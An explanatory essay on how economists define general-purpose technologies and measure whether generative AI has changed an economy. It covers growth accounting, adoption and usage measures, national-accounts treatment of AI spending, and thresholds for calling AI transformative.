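# What counts as a transformative general-purpose technology, and how to tell whether one has already changed an economy

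## What is being measured: output, productivity and the use of a technology

A general-purpose technology is one that most sectors of an economy use, that keeps improving, and that makes further invention in those sectors more productive. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the usual historical examples. The current candidate is generative AI, which produces text, code, images or actions on request, as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do. Whether such a technology has transformed an economy depends instead on how large its effect on the whole economy has been.

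A technology can be in use almost everywhere while national productivity barely moves, as the economist Robert Solow remarked of computers in 1987. Surveys of generative AI show a similar gap. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), about 55 percent of American workers said they had used AI on the job for at least one of eleven listed tasks. European Central Bank economists put the share of workers using AI in eleven euro-area countries at 52 percent in 2026, up from 26 percent in 2024, according to the Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026). Yet 89 percent of the executives surveyed for the National Bureau of Economic Research's four-country study, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, reported that AI had no effect on labour productivity.

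These findings are compatible, because they concern different quantities.

### Output and output per hour

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces for final use in a given period. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) describes three ways to calculate it. The paper was written for the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American accounts. The first method adds up final spending (consumption, investment, government purchases and exports) and subtracts imports. The second adds up the incomes that production generates, chiefly pay and profits. The third takes each industry's output and subtracts its intermediate inputs, which are the energy, materials and services it buys from others and uses up. The result is the industry's value added, and the value added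 of all industries sums to GDP.

Labour productivity is inflation-adjusted output per hour worked. The headline American figure covers only the business sector, usually without farms. It leaves out government, households and many nonprofit bodies because, according to the methods handbook in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* pages, statisticians estimate their output mainly from what they pay their staff. Measured output there moves with inputs, so measured productivity hardly grows even if staff get more done. The headline figure therefore misses the gains that a widely used technology brings to these sectors. If AI let a tax office process twice as many returns with the same staff, the figure would not change.

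Output per hour can rise for several reasons. Growth accounting, the standard way to separate them, divides the growth of labour productivity into three parts.

Capital deepening is growth in the equipment, software and buildings available for each hour of work. People produce more in an hour when they have a better machine.

Labour quality, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics calls labour composition, rises when hours shift towards workers with more education or experience. The agency sorts hours by workers' characteristics, such as age and schooling, and gives more weight to groups that earn more.

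Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Its growth is the output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of measured labour and capital. That remainder includes the effects of technical progress, better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources to more efficient firms, as well as any errors in measuring output or inputs.

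The identity that connects them comes from a model that Solow published in 1957. Output depends on capital, on labour, and on a technology term that multiplies both. Taking growth rates and subtracting the growth of hours from each side gives:

growth of output per hour = α × (growth of capital per hour) + (1 − α) × (growth of labour quality) + (growth of TFP)

Here α is capital's share of income. It is the weight on capital because, if markets are competitive and doubling all inputs doubles output, an input's share of income equals the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by 1 percent. Where firms have a lot of market power, these weights are wrong, and the error becomes part of measured TFP.

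Suppose capital earns 40 percent of income and labour earns 60 percent. Over a year, capital per hour grows by 2.5 percent, labour quality by 0.5 percent and output per hour by 2 percent. Capital deepening contributes 0.4 × 2.5, or 1.0 percentage point, and labour quality contributes 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3 points. The remaining 0.7 points are TFP growth, which nobody observes directly. Real figures are similar. For 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) release splits growth of 2.2 percent into 0.9 points from capital, 0.4 from labour composition and 0.8 from TFP, with a small rounding difference.

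If companies build data centres faster, so that capital per hour grows by 3.5 percent instead of 2.5, and nothing else changes, labour productivity growth rises from 2.0 to 2.4 percent while TFP growth stays at 0.7. Someone looking only at labour productivity would see an acceleration, although no firm has learned to produce more from the same inputs. Sytsma (2025), of the research organisation RAND, warns in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* that a temporary surge of investment like this can give a misleading signal about the longer run. Economists therefore tend to look to TFP for evidence that a technology has changed how production works.

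Gains from AI are hard to divide cleanly between labour quality and TFP. Sytsma expects that AI tools which improve the performance of inexperienced workers could appear in the statistics as higher labour quality, but the official method makes that doubtful. It counts a 25-year-old graduate as the same kind of worker before and after getting an AI assistant, so the gain would go to TFP unless the assistant changes who works or what the different groups earn.

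Small differences between these growth rates matter because they compound. An economy whose output per hour grows by 1.5 percent a year produces 16.1 percent more per hour after a decade. At 2.2 percent a year, the gain is 24.3 percent. If both start at the same level, the faster economy ends the decade with about 7 percent more output per hour than the slower one (1.243 / 1.161 ≈ 1.07). At these rates, output per hour doubles in 32 years in the faster economy and 47 in the slower one. US output per hour grew at roughly the slower rate in the 2010s and has grown at roughly the faster rate since mid-2022, though how much of the difference is due to AI is disputed. Chad Syverson, a University of Chicago economist, gets the same 7 percent in *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), written for the Economic Innovation Group, but his figure is for GDP per person, which is equivalent only if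 hours worked per person hold steady.

### Access, adoption, intensity and effect

Statements that "everyone is using AI" run together four facts that need separate evidence.

Access means that a firm or worker could use the technology if they chose to. Access to generative AI is cheap because, as Sytsma points out, firms reach it through cloud platforms and software interfaces and don't need to build physical infrastructure. This means that access can spread very fast, but also that it is weak evidence of use or of any economic effect.

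Adoption means that firms or workers use a technology at all, and an adoption rate is the share that do. The rate depends heavily on the question asked. The Census Bureau's 55 percent includes anyone who had used AI for any of the eleven tasks, while the bureau's separate survey of businesses asks whether the firm used AI in the last two weeks. The rate also depends on the weighting. Suppose one firm has 910 employees, nine others have 10 each, and only the large one uses AI. The firm-weighted rate, which counts every firm equally, is 10 percent, and the employment-weighted rate, which counts firms by their staff, is 91 percent, and both are correct. Because large firms generally do adopt AI more often than small ones, published rates for the same country and month can differ widely for this reason alone.

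Intensity is how much adopters use the technology, in hours, tasks, messages or spending. In the European Central Bank's survey, workers who use AI do so on about three days a week, the Cyprus Mail reported. More than two-thirds of the senior executives in the NBER study use AI in a typical week, but for an average of only about an hour and a half. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a US Federal Reserve note, points out that headline adoption figures do not reflect intensity, which surveys suggest is still low even where adoption is broad.

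No single number captures intensity either. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of companies that use the business version of ChatGPT, works with several:

- messages per employee in the weeks when the firm is active, for the amount of use
- weekly active users per employee, for how far use has spread through the workforce
- output tokens per employee (tokens are the word fragments in which a model produces text), for the volume of work the model generates
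- messages per active user, for how heavily the people who do use it rely on it

A firm where every employee asks one question a week and a firm where a few programmers run the model all day can look alike on one of these measures and very different on another. Adoption can even be higher where intensity is lower. In the same study, larger firms are more likely to adopt, but among adopters, larger firms show less use per employee.

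The effect on output is the difference between what a firm or a country produced and what it would have produced without the technology. Researchers can't observe the second quantity, so they estimate it from an experiment, a comparison with similar firms that did not adopt the technology, or a model. Usage data record only access, adoption and intensity, so a count of ten million messages would be the same whether each message replaced a day's work or was sent for amusement.

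Some surveys ask workers how much time a technology saves them. The U.S. Census Bureau asked people who had used AI at work in the past week how many extra hours they would have needed without it. A quarter answered less than one hour, and 31 percent answered one to two hours. These answers are guesses, and even accurate ones measure only time saved, which adds to output only if the worker or the firm puts it to productive use.

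A proposal from Brookings, the Washington research institute, would combine official surveys with providers' records in a single index of how intensively each sector and region uses generative AI. The index would largely fix the weakness of adoption rates, but it would still measure use rather than output or productivity.

### Where AI spending enters the national accounts

The national accounts are the usual place to look for an effect on output, but what they show about AI depends on how statisticians classify business purchases. A purchase is either an intermediate input, which is used up in current production, or an investment, which is used in production for years. Statisticians normally count a monthly AI subscription for staff as an intermediate input and a data centre as an investment.

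In an example from Highfill and colleagues, a software firm pays $25 for three months of an AI code generator and uses it to write a custom program, which it sells for $100. The customer's purchase counts as investment in software, so GDP rises by $100 in total. The $25 is value added for the AI provider, and accountants subtract it from the software firm's sales, which leaves that firm with $75 of value added. If the firm had written the same program without the tool and sold it for the same price, GDP would still have risen by $100, but the split between the two companies would have been different. If the tool made the programmers faster, the benefit should appear in the software firm's profits, where nobody can tell it apart from the effects of good management or a client who pays well.

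Other transactions appear elsewhere in the accounts. The cases below draw on that paper and on *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), in which three Bank of Italy economists trace how AI enters American GDP.

| Transaction | Entry in the US accounts | Effect on measured GDP |
|---|---|---|
| A consumer pays for a ChatGPT subscription | Consumption | Adds directly |
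| A company buys subscriptions for its staff | Intermediate input | Adds to the provider's value added, reduces the buyer's |
| A company orders custom software that includes AI | Investment | Adds at purchase, and the software then counts as capital |
| A cloud company builds a data centre | Investment | Adds at once, less the value of imported equipment |
| A foreign firm rents computing in a US data centre | Export | Adds directly |

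Investment therefore shows up first, because building a data centre adds to GDP before anyone uses it. A construction boom can lift growth even if the technology later disappoints. Imports offset much of this increase, because most AI servers come from abroad. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that technology investment contributed more than 1 percentage point to annualised US growth in the first quarter of 2025, but only about 0.3 points after they subtracted imported technology goods.

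Once the data centre is running, it is part of the capital stock, and growth accounting counts its contribution to output as capital deepening. But suppose a law firm subscribes to an AI service and handles more cases with the same lawyers and computers. Its value added rises by the extra fees minus the subscription. Since its capital and hours have not changed, the gain shows up as TFP. If the law firm is in Milan and the data centre in Virginia, the Italian accounts contain no AI capital. Any benefit beyond the price of the subscription would look like Italian lawyers becoming more efficient, with nothing in the accounts to explain why.

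Businesses also rent instead of own often enough to shift the totals. A draft chapter for the United Nations standard on national accounts notes that businesses have replaced owned hardware and software with purchased cloud services on a large scale, mostly as intermediate inputs. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Super Intelligence* ("super intelligence" is the agency's new name for AI), the productivity figures capture AI use implicitly, through the measure of software capital. But a three-month licence like the one in the BEA example would fall outside that measure and count as a purchased service, which the agency treats as a separate input in its productivity figures for individual industries.

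The BEA's tables also have no product category that covers AI alone, even though they distinguish three types of powered circular saw blade for woodworking, as Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) point out in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*. The statistics have no AI industry either. With these categories, the agency's director, Arora (2026), can say little more than that capital growth in the information industry was among the top contributors to US growth between 2021 and 2024, and that this is consistent with a large role for AI investment.

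Researchers have to estimate AI spending indirectly. A common method is to extend the pre-2023 trend in computer spending and count any spending above it as AI spending. Soto and colleagues expect this approximation to become less reliable as other changes build up in the data. They add that statisticians may attribute AI's gains to capital deepening when they belong to total factor productivity (TFP), or the reverse, and that part of AI's contribution is spread across all the industries that buy it as an input. Finding no AI effect in one part of the accounts therefore doesn't show that AI has had no effect.

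## What makes a technology general-purpose

Because the national accounts show AI's contribution poorly, economists have also asked what kind of technology it is. If generative AI belongs in a class with steam power and electricity, their history offers some guide to what it might do. Most economists still define that class by wide use, continuing improvement and a boost to further invention, the three criteria that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg proposed in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992).

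Wide use, which Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call pervasiveness, can link sectors that have nothing else in common. Manufacturers put early transistors into hearing aids, then radios, televisions and computers. They later put chips into cars, camcorders and medical scanners.

A general-purpose technology also makes research and development (R&D) more productive in the industries that use it, an effect called innovational complementarities. A faster microprocessor, for example, speeds up existing computers and also lets computer firms develop machines and programs that the old chip could not have supported. Almost every industry uses screws, but a better screw would do little for most firms' R&D.

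### Why separate firms invent too little

In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, one firm makes the core technology and chooses its quality, z, and its price. Each sector that uses the technology chooses how far to advance its own products and methods, a level labeled T. The sector's profit rises with z and T and falls with the price. The crucial assumption is that raising T adds more profit when z is larger, meaning that the cross-derivative of profit with respect to z and T is positive.

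Suppose a chipmaker releases a better chip. Computer makers now earn more from each dollar of R&D, so they spend more on it, and the level of their technology, T, rises. Better computers increase the demand for good chips, which raises the chipmaker's return on research, so chip quality, z, rises again. As chips improve and their price falls, sectors that had no use for them start buying them, and the market grows further.

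The loop is weaker than it should be because nobody in it collects the full return on an invention. The chipmaker has to charge more than the cost of making one more chip to pay for its research. But the higher price takes part of what computer makers would gain from their own inventions, so they invent less. No single price gives both sides the right incentive. If chips sold at the cost of making one more, computer makers would have the right incentive, but the chipmaker would have nothing to spend on research. If the chipmaker could charge every customer the most that customer would pay, it would have the right incentive, but its customers would have no incentive to invent.

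Sectors that use the same technology also affect one another. When carmakers buy more chips, they help pay for improvements that also benefit hearing-aid makers, but carmakers have no reason to take that benefit into account. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg suggest this is why large, demanding customers have mattered so much. In the 1950s and 1960s, the US Defense Department paid for electronic components well beyond what manufacturers could then make, and other buyers later benefited. Railways did something similar for steel in the 19th century.

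An example with invented numbers shows the effect of the feedback. The core firm chooses z, and each of two using sectors chooses its own T. Each using sector gets a value of z + T + ½zT from the technology, and the price splits that value evenly between buyer and seller. Research costs the core firm z² and each using sector ½T². A using sector gains ½(1 + ½z) from one more unit of T, at a cost of T, so it stops at T = ½(1 + ½z). The core firm sells to both sectors and stops at z = ½(1 + ½T). Both conditions hold when z and T are ⅔. A planner who counted everyone's gains would set both at 2, three times as high, and the total value after research costs would be 4 instead of about 2.2. Without the ½zT term, the firms would choose ½ and the planner 1, which is only twice as high. Complementarity therefore makes the technology more valuable and widens the gap between what firms do and what would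 be best.

That explains the "too little" in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's phrase "too little, too late". The delay comes from poor foresight. In a second version of the model, the two sides take turns, each improving its product in response to the other's latest. The less a firm can foresee of the other side's next product, the more it behaves as if the current one will last, and the smaller each improvement becomes. Personal computer makers in the early 1990s knew that Intel's next chip was due in late 1992 with at least twice the performance of the last, so they could start designing for it early. Contracts, alliances and standards bodies spread this kind of information, but firms in each sector would rather leave the work of arranging them to others.

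The proof of the shortfall depends on the assumption that the core firm's share of the total gains does not grow as quality improves. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg thought this plausible but could not guarantee it.

### A broader definition

The main alternative comes from Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar, who set it out in a 2005 book and defended it in a later review, *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* (Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, 2017). They keep the three ideas but list six characteristics:

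- It develops together with a cluster of supporting technologies, as electricity did with generators and transmission lines.
- It makes many further inventions possible.
- Some of those inventions change economic, social or political structures.
- It has no close substitutes.
- It has a wide array of applications.
- It starts out crude and grows more complex.

Under their preferred definition, a technology is general-purpose if most of the economy uses it, even if everyone uses it for the same thing. This includes the printing press, the railway and the three-masted sailing ship, which a definition based on many different uses might leave out. They also treat a general-purpose technology as a body of knowledge that develops over time, so they count the knowledge of how to generate and distribute electricity, not the dynamo alone.

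Their list does not include productivity. Other economists, including Jovanovic and Rousseau, made a long-lasting effect on the whole economy part of the definition. Bekar and colleagues object that if every general-purpose technology has a large effect by definition, nobody can investigate whether or when such technologies have large effects.

### Does the category mean anything?

Scholars disagree about how many general-purpose technologies there have been. Some accept only steam, electricity and, with less agreement, information technology since the industrial revolution. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg thought there were a handful in every era. Bekar and colleagues include bronze, the aeroplane, lasers and biotechnology. Their review treats the economic historian Alexander Field's 2011 criticisms as representative. Field pointed out that a felt-tipped pen has many purposes but hardly matters,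 while the cotton gin had one purpose and arguably a large effect on productivity.

Bekar and colleagues reply that the pen fails their test because it has many close substitutes, and that a single-purpose invention can be important without contradicting the theory. They accept that technologies lie on a continuum and that the dividing line is a matter of judgement. They argue that economists also sort industries into monopolies and competitive markets, although no exact number of firms separates the two.

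It is harder to say when a technology becomes general-purpose, because people tend to apply the label in hindsight. According to the review, the electronic computer clearly did not qualify in 1950 and clearly did by 1990, but exactly when it began to qualify is debatable. Some candidates never do, so calling a young technology general-purpose is partly a forecast. Hydrogen fuel cells, for example, had much of the potential but had not become efficient enough for most of the economy to adopt them.

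Calling a technology general-purpose is also a forecast that is hard to prove wrong. Bekar and colleagues argue that evidence can show that a technology qualifies but can rarely show that it doesn't, since further research might find uses and inventions that earlier research missed. They make an exception for technologies like the felt-tipped pen, whose uses could all be listed. Their logic is sound, but it makes the label easy to apply. For example, *AI and the Economy* (2026) concludes in a few sentences that AI meets all three criteria, based on its uses in fields such as medicine, finance and transport.

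Field also doubted that steam, electricity and computing had enough in common to justify a shared category. Bekar and colleagues answer that every theory leaves out detail and that this one has proved useful in models of growth. But they concede that the concept "may or may not be useful to economic historians", so much of Field's objection still applies to AI. Anyone who predicts AI's future from electricity's past is making a historical argument that works only if the two histories are alike.

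### How researchers measure the criteria

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model implies a direct test, which relates productivity growth to R&D in the core sector, R&D in the using sectors, and the product of the two amounts. A separate positive effect from the product would indicate that the two kinds of R&D complement each other. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expected this complementarity to be strong early in a technology's era and to shrink towards the end. The test needs R&D data for most of the sectors that use the technology, so researchers usually rely on more indirect measures.

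Researchers measure pervasiveness by counting the industries that use a technology or the job postings that list skills in it. Postings show where employers will pay for a skill, but they miss staff who start using a tool that no posting mentioned.

The standard measure of improvement is the quality-adjusted price, which is what buyers pay for a fixed amount of performance. Graphics chips, which run most generative AI, are an example. In 2007 a $349 chip delivered 0.3 teraflops (trillion calculations per second), and in 2024 a $299 chip delivered 15.1. The sticker price fell by only 14 percent, but the price of one teraflop fell from about $1,160 to about $20. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, who give these figures in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026), put the decline at 24 percent a year, continuously compounded, which is equivalent to a drop of about 21 percent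 from one year to the next.

Follow-on invention is the hardest to observe, and most studies use patent citations. To calculate a common generality index, researchers take the share of a patent's later citations that come from each technical field, square the shares, add them up and subtract the total from one. A patent scores 0 if all its citations come from a single field and 0.8 if they come equally from five.

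Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas reported in 2004 that electricity patents had lower generality scores and fewer citations than patents in other fields, and concluded that electricity did not fit the usual definitions of a general-purpose technology. Bekar and colleagues blame the use of patent citations as a measure. The inventor of a washing machine or a radio had no legal reason to cite a patent on electricity, and firms never patented much of the factory redesign that electric motors made possible. Almost every industry depends on electricity, so the flaw is more likely to be in the measure. Citations can show that some follow-on invention took place, but a low count doesn't show that there was little of it.

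### Inventions in the method of invention

Some technologies raise growth by making research itself more productive. The economist Zvi Griliches wrote in 1957 that hybrid corn was the invention of a method of inventing, because breeders could use it to develop new varieties for one locality after another.

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope to illustrate three ways a technology can affect productivity growth. The light bulb represents a one-off gain. If a device raises output per hour by 5 percent wherever firms adopt it, and adoption takes ten years, growth is about half a percentage point higher for that decade and then returns to its old rate, though output per hour stays 5 percent higher. The dynamo represents a general-purpose technology, which can keep growth higher for longer because each improvement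 prompts new inventions in the sectors that use it. The microscope represents an invention in the method of invention, which raises growth by lowering the cost of new discoveries.

A general-purpose technology has to spread through ordinary production, but an invention in the method of invention can have a large effect even if only laboratories use it. A technology can be both, like the computer, which businesses use to run payrolls and researchers use to simulate molecules.

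### Generative AI against the criteria

Calvino, Haerle and Liu (2025) conclude in an OECD review, *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, that generative AI "appears to exhibit" all three characteristics. Baily and colleagues (2026) find suggestive evidence that it is both a general-purpose technology and an invention in the method of invention. The evidence is much stronger for some criteria than for others.

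Generative AI is spreading unevenly. Baily and colleagues report that in May 2026, 31 percent of job postings in the information sector mentioned AI or related skills, up from 10 percent in 2021, while the average across all sectors was 7 percent. These figures cover every kind of AI. Surveys of workers show much broader use, though much of it is light.

Improvement is the best established of the three, provided it is measured properly. The OECD review found that the computing power used to train AI models grew 4.4-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024, according to PPC Land's *Generative AI shows characteristics of general purpose technology*. That growth mostly reflects how much more developers were putting in, whereas productivity depends on whether users get more for the same cost. The evidence for that is also strong. Baily and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of training a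 comparable model halved about every eight months through 2024, a fall of roughly 65 percent a year. Nvidia's 2024 generation of chips produced about four times as much model output per second as earlier ones for similar power. Making models bigger had begun to bring diminishing returns by 2022, but developers found other ways to improve them, such as letting a model work through a problem at length before it answers.

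The case for follow-on invention is weaker. Baily and colleagues point to new products such as ChatGPT, coding assistants, software that connects AI models to robots, and agents that handle medical paperwork. But AI developers made several of these, which in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's terms are closer to improvements in the core technology than to inventions by the sectors that use it.

Patenting has spread further into those sectors. According to PPC Land, the OECD review found generative AI patents in 21 application areas between 2000 and 2023, including 32,780 in software, 5,994 in life and medical sciences and 1,420 in banking and finance. The review also found that some inventions outside the field cited generative AI, and that later generative AI patents cited those inventions. These citations are about as close as patent data can come to showing the feedback loop in Bresnahan and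 Trajtenberg's model.

However, much of the OECD's citation evidence concerns patents from 2010 to 2020, before ChatGPT, when the field centred on an older type of model used mainly to produce images. More recent figures come from *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. By 2025, patents on large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, outnumbered those on the older type by almost three to one. The number of new generative AI inventions in published patents rose from about 14,000 in 2023 to 18,862 in 2024 and 37,808 in 2025. Some of the new owners are companies that use the technology but are well outside the software industry. State Grid, China's electricity company, holds 1,144 of these patents, 853 of them published in 2024 and 2025. Bosch, the German engineering company, has entered the top 25 owners.

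The total exaggerates the boom. The Japanese company SoftBank alone published nearly 3,000 patents, almost all of them in 2025, which accounts for about a sixth of that year's increase. Inventors in China produced roughly three-quarters of the patents from 2024 and 2025, and Chinese applicants usually file only at home. Patenting an invention in more than one jurisdiction suggests that the owner expects it to be worth the cost, but only about 9 percent of the 2025 inventions had patents published in more than one. The number of such inventions rose by 71 percent between 2023 and 2025, compared with about 170 percent overall. Some of the gap will close as owners of recent patents file abroad. Moreover, WIPO counts inventions that involve generative AI, whereas the criterion requires that generative AI has made R&D more productive in the sectors that use it.

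Software offers more direct evidence. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) found that generative AI leads programmers to experiment more with libraries (packages of ready-made code) that are new to them, and to combine libraries in ways nobody had tried before. This is close to what the criterion describes, but software is the industry where one would most expect to find it, and a new combination of libraries is not necessarily valuable.

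The evidence that generative AI speeds up research in general is also indirect. Baily and colleagues describe plausible uses, from repairing imperfect telescope images to drafting grant applications, but leave open whether the drafting saves time once researchers have checked and edited the results. They also report that since 2023 about 60 public companies a quarter have mentioned AI in connection with research on their conference calls. That count includes older machine learning, and companies have obvious reasons to mention AI to investors. American AI patents rose by about 50 percent, but had reached that level by 2019, three years before ChatGPT.

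Follow-on invention is therefore the least well established criterion, especially where it requires firms to reorganise. Baily and colleagues call it an open question whether firms will do so. They cite Bresnahan's 2024 observation that firms had mostly adopted AI where they needed little complementary invention, such as in companies that had been digital from the start. If generative AI follows the same path, it could spread widely and still prompt much less invention than electricity did.

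### Why the label leaves the size open

Stronger evidence that a technology meets all three criteria would still not show how large its effect on the economy is. Lasers have all six of Bekar and colleagues' characteristics. Shops, hospitals and observatories use them, and they made many inventions possible. But lasers fitted into the existing structure of the economy and caused none of the upheaval that steam and electricity did.

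Baily and colleagues note that recent productivity growth already includes the gains from earlier digital technologies, including machine learning, and that those gains may be fading. Generative AI might have to contribute as much as those technologies did just to maintain the current rate of growth. In that case, it would make the economy richer than it would otherwise have been, but growth would not accelerate.

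Carlaw and Lipsey found something similar in 2011, when they simulated an economy with several overlapping general-purpose technologies. Growth didn't consistently speed up or slow down when a new one arrived, because the effects of technologies at different stages usually cancelled out. It picked up noticeably only in some cases, such as when several technologies arrived together or one was unusually powerful, and none of the three criteria measures how powerful a technology is.

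## How large an effect must be to count as transformative

Economists and AI researchers apply "transformative" to growth effects that differ in size by a factor of about twenty. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* argues that AI can be transformative "in the same way the internet was", by raising productivity and changing habits. Others reserve the word for a change as large as the Industrial Revolution, so productivity figures that easily pass the lower threshold could fall far short of the higher one.

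### Thresholds stated as growth rates

The lowest threshold comes from the record of earlier general-purpose technologies, which Syverson's paper for the Economic Innovation Group says raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two. US output per hour grew 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s, so a similar increase would bring its growth to between 2.5 and 3 percent, roughly the pace of the 1995–2004 boom. One extra point a year for ten years would leave output per hour about 10 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, and an extra 1.5 points for twenty years would leave it about 34 percent higher.

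*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets a higher threshold. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the paper calls AI transformative if it raises TFP growth to at least three to five times its historical average. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, assumes that US TFP would grow by 1 percent a year without AI. With that rate as the average, the threshold is 3 to 5 percent a year.

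Output per hour would grow faster than TFP, because higher TFP makes investment more profitable and firms add capital. In the standard growth model, once capital has caught up, output per hour grows at the rate of TFP growth divided by labour's share of income. If labour's share is 60 percent and TFP grows 3 to 5 percent a year, output per hour grows 5 to 8.3 percent. If the historical average for TFP growth is 1.5 percent instead of 1, the range is 7.5 to 12.5 percent.

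The highest threshold in common use is growth in total output of 30 percent a year, about ten times the average rate of the industrial era. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal mention it in a 2024 draft of their agenda, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, and credit it to a report by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a reason to think such growth is possible. It defines transformative AI as AI that could do every economically valuable task better than people. If production no longer needed workers, output could grow about as fast as the stock of computing power, which by the paper's estimate has historically grown 20 to 30 percent a year. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, uses a threshold of 20 percent.

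| Threshold | Growth per year | Time to double | Level after ten years (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| For comparison: US output per hour in the 2010s | 1.5% | 47 years | 116 |
| Ordinary general-purpose technology (output per hour) | 2.5–3% | 23–28 years | 128–134 |
| Three to five times TFP growth of 1 percent (output per hour) | 5–8.3% | 9–14 years | 163–222 |
| Nordhaus's singularity (total output) | 20% | 3.8 years | 619 |
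| Open Philanthropy's threshold (total output) | 30% | 2.6 years | 1,379 |

### Comparisons with the Industrial Revolution

The best-known definition of transformative AI sets no numerical threshold. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, defined it as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution".

A transformative effect is hard to define by a growth rate, because growth was slow even during the Industrial Revolution. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, the economists Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson estimate that English productivity grew by about 2 percent per decade between 1600 and 1800 and by 5 percent per decade between 1810 and 1860. The second figure is only about half a percent a year, which would raise worries about stagnation in a rich country today.

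One could instead compare the size of the acceleration. Productivity growth rose to about two and a half times its earlier rate, and the same multiple today would raise TFP growth from 1 to 2.5 percent, which is below Brynjolfsson and colleagues' threshold. One could also compare the total change but require it sooner, as their 2024 draft does when it adds that the transition should take much less time than the earlier ones. English productivity rose by about 28 percent in the fifty years after 1810, and matching that in five years would take growth of 5 percent a year. British output per person has risen roughly tenfold since the early nineteenth century, and matching that in ten years would take growth of 26 percent a year, close to the highest threshold in the table. Karnofsky's comparison is therefore compatible with almost any of the other thresholds, depending on what one compares.

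In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) distinguish three levels of transformative change to reduce the confusion. All three require a change that is practically irreversible, meaning no motivated group could undo it with the knowledge and resources available.

- Narrowly transformative AI changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
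- Transformative AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. A key sign is a rise in productivity across the economy.
- Radically transformative AI also causes radical changes in the measures of human progress and well-being, on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

The middle level corresponds to the ordinary general-purpose technology, so Syverson's 1 to 1.5 points is a reasonable figure for it. AI that made mass surveillance cheap and permanent would reach the lowest level even if GDP never changed. No single technology has clearly reached the highest level alone. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think a cluster of technologies probably produced the earlier revolutions, but that AI may be more like a cluster than a single invention. Their definitions all concern a technology's potential, so they are better suited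 to discussing the future than to judging whether an economy has already changed.

### A higher level or faster growth

A growth threshold also needs a duration, because a one-off gain like the light bulb's raises growth only until the technology has spread. Baily and colleagues explain the dynamo's longer-lasting effect as a series of overlapping one-off gains. Firms found new uses for electric power before earlier improvements had finished spreading, and the dynamo itself kept getting better and cheaper.

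Suppose one technology raises output per hour by 50 percent over five years and then has no further effect. Growth runs more than 8 percentage points above normal for those five years. A second technology permanently adds one percentage point to annual growth. It takes 41 years to catch up with the first, but after a century it has raised output per hour by 170 percent. Only the first technology ever passes the TFP-based threshold, and only for a few years, although the second eventually raises output far more.

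During the first five years, nobody could tell from the growth rate alone whether the 8-point acceleration would last. In Syverson's figures, the boosts from past general-purpose technologies lasted a decade or two, which is a reason for caution. On that record, even the dynamo led to a long rise to a higher level, not a permanent change in the growth rate.

### The share of tasks automated

Some definitions are based on how much work AI can do rather than on growth rates. The 2024 draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues gives the example of the investor Vinod Khosla, whose threshold is AI that can perform 80 percent of the tasks in 80 percent of jobs. Such definitions are appealing because tests of AI capability are available much sooner than productivity statistics.

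Brynjolfsson and colleagues object that the list of human tasks changes as technology does. Machines have probably already taken over more than 80 percent of the tasks that people did in 1800. The share of American workers who farm has fallen since then from around three-quarters to less than 2 percent. People moved to work that mostly did not exist before, so the share of existing tasks that needed a person never fell to 20 percent.

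Automating the same share of tasks can raise annual growth by a lot or a little, depending on how long it takes. Suppose production needs 100 tasks in fixed proportions, each takes the same amount of labour, and machines take over 80 of them at no cost. Workers move to the remaining 20 and can now do five times as much of each, so output rises fivefold. If this happens over ten years, growth averages 17 percent a year. If it takes two centuries, growth averages 0.8 percent a year, which would not count as an acceleration.

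New tasks complicate the count further. Korinek and colleagues cite estimates by Acemoglu and Restrepo that new tasks for American workers appeared about as fast as existing ones were automated between 1947 and 1987, but about half as fast from 1987 to 2017. Nordhaus describes a race between automating tasks and inventing them, in which people will have moved on to other tasks by the time AI has mastered those of 2016. He thinks this could change if machines took over automating tasks.

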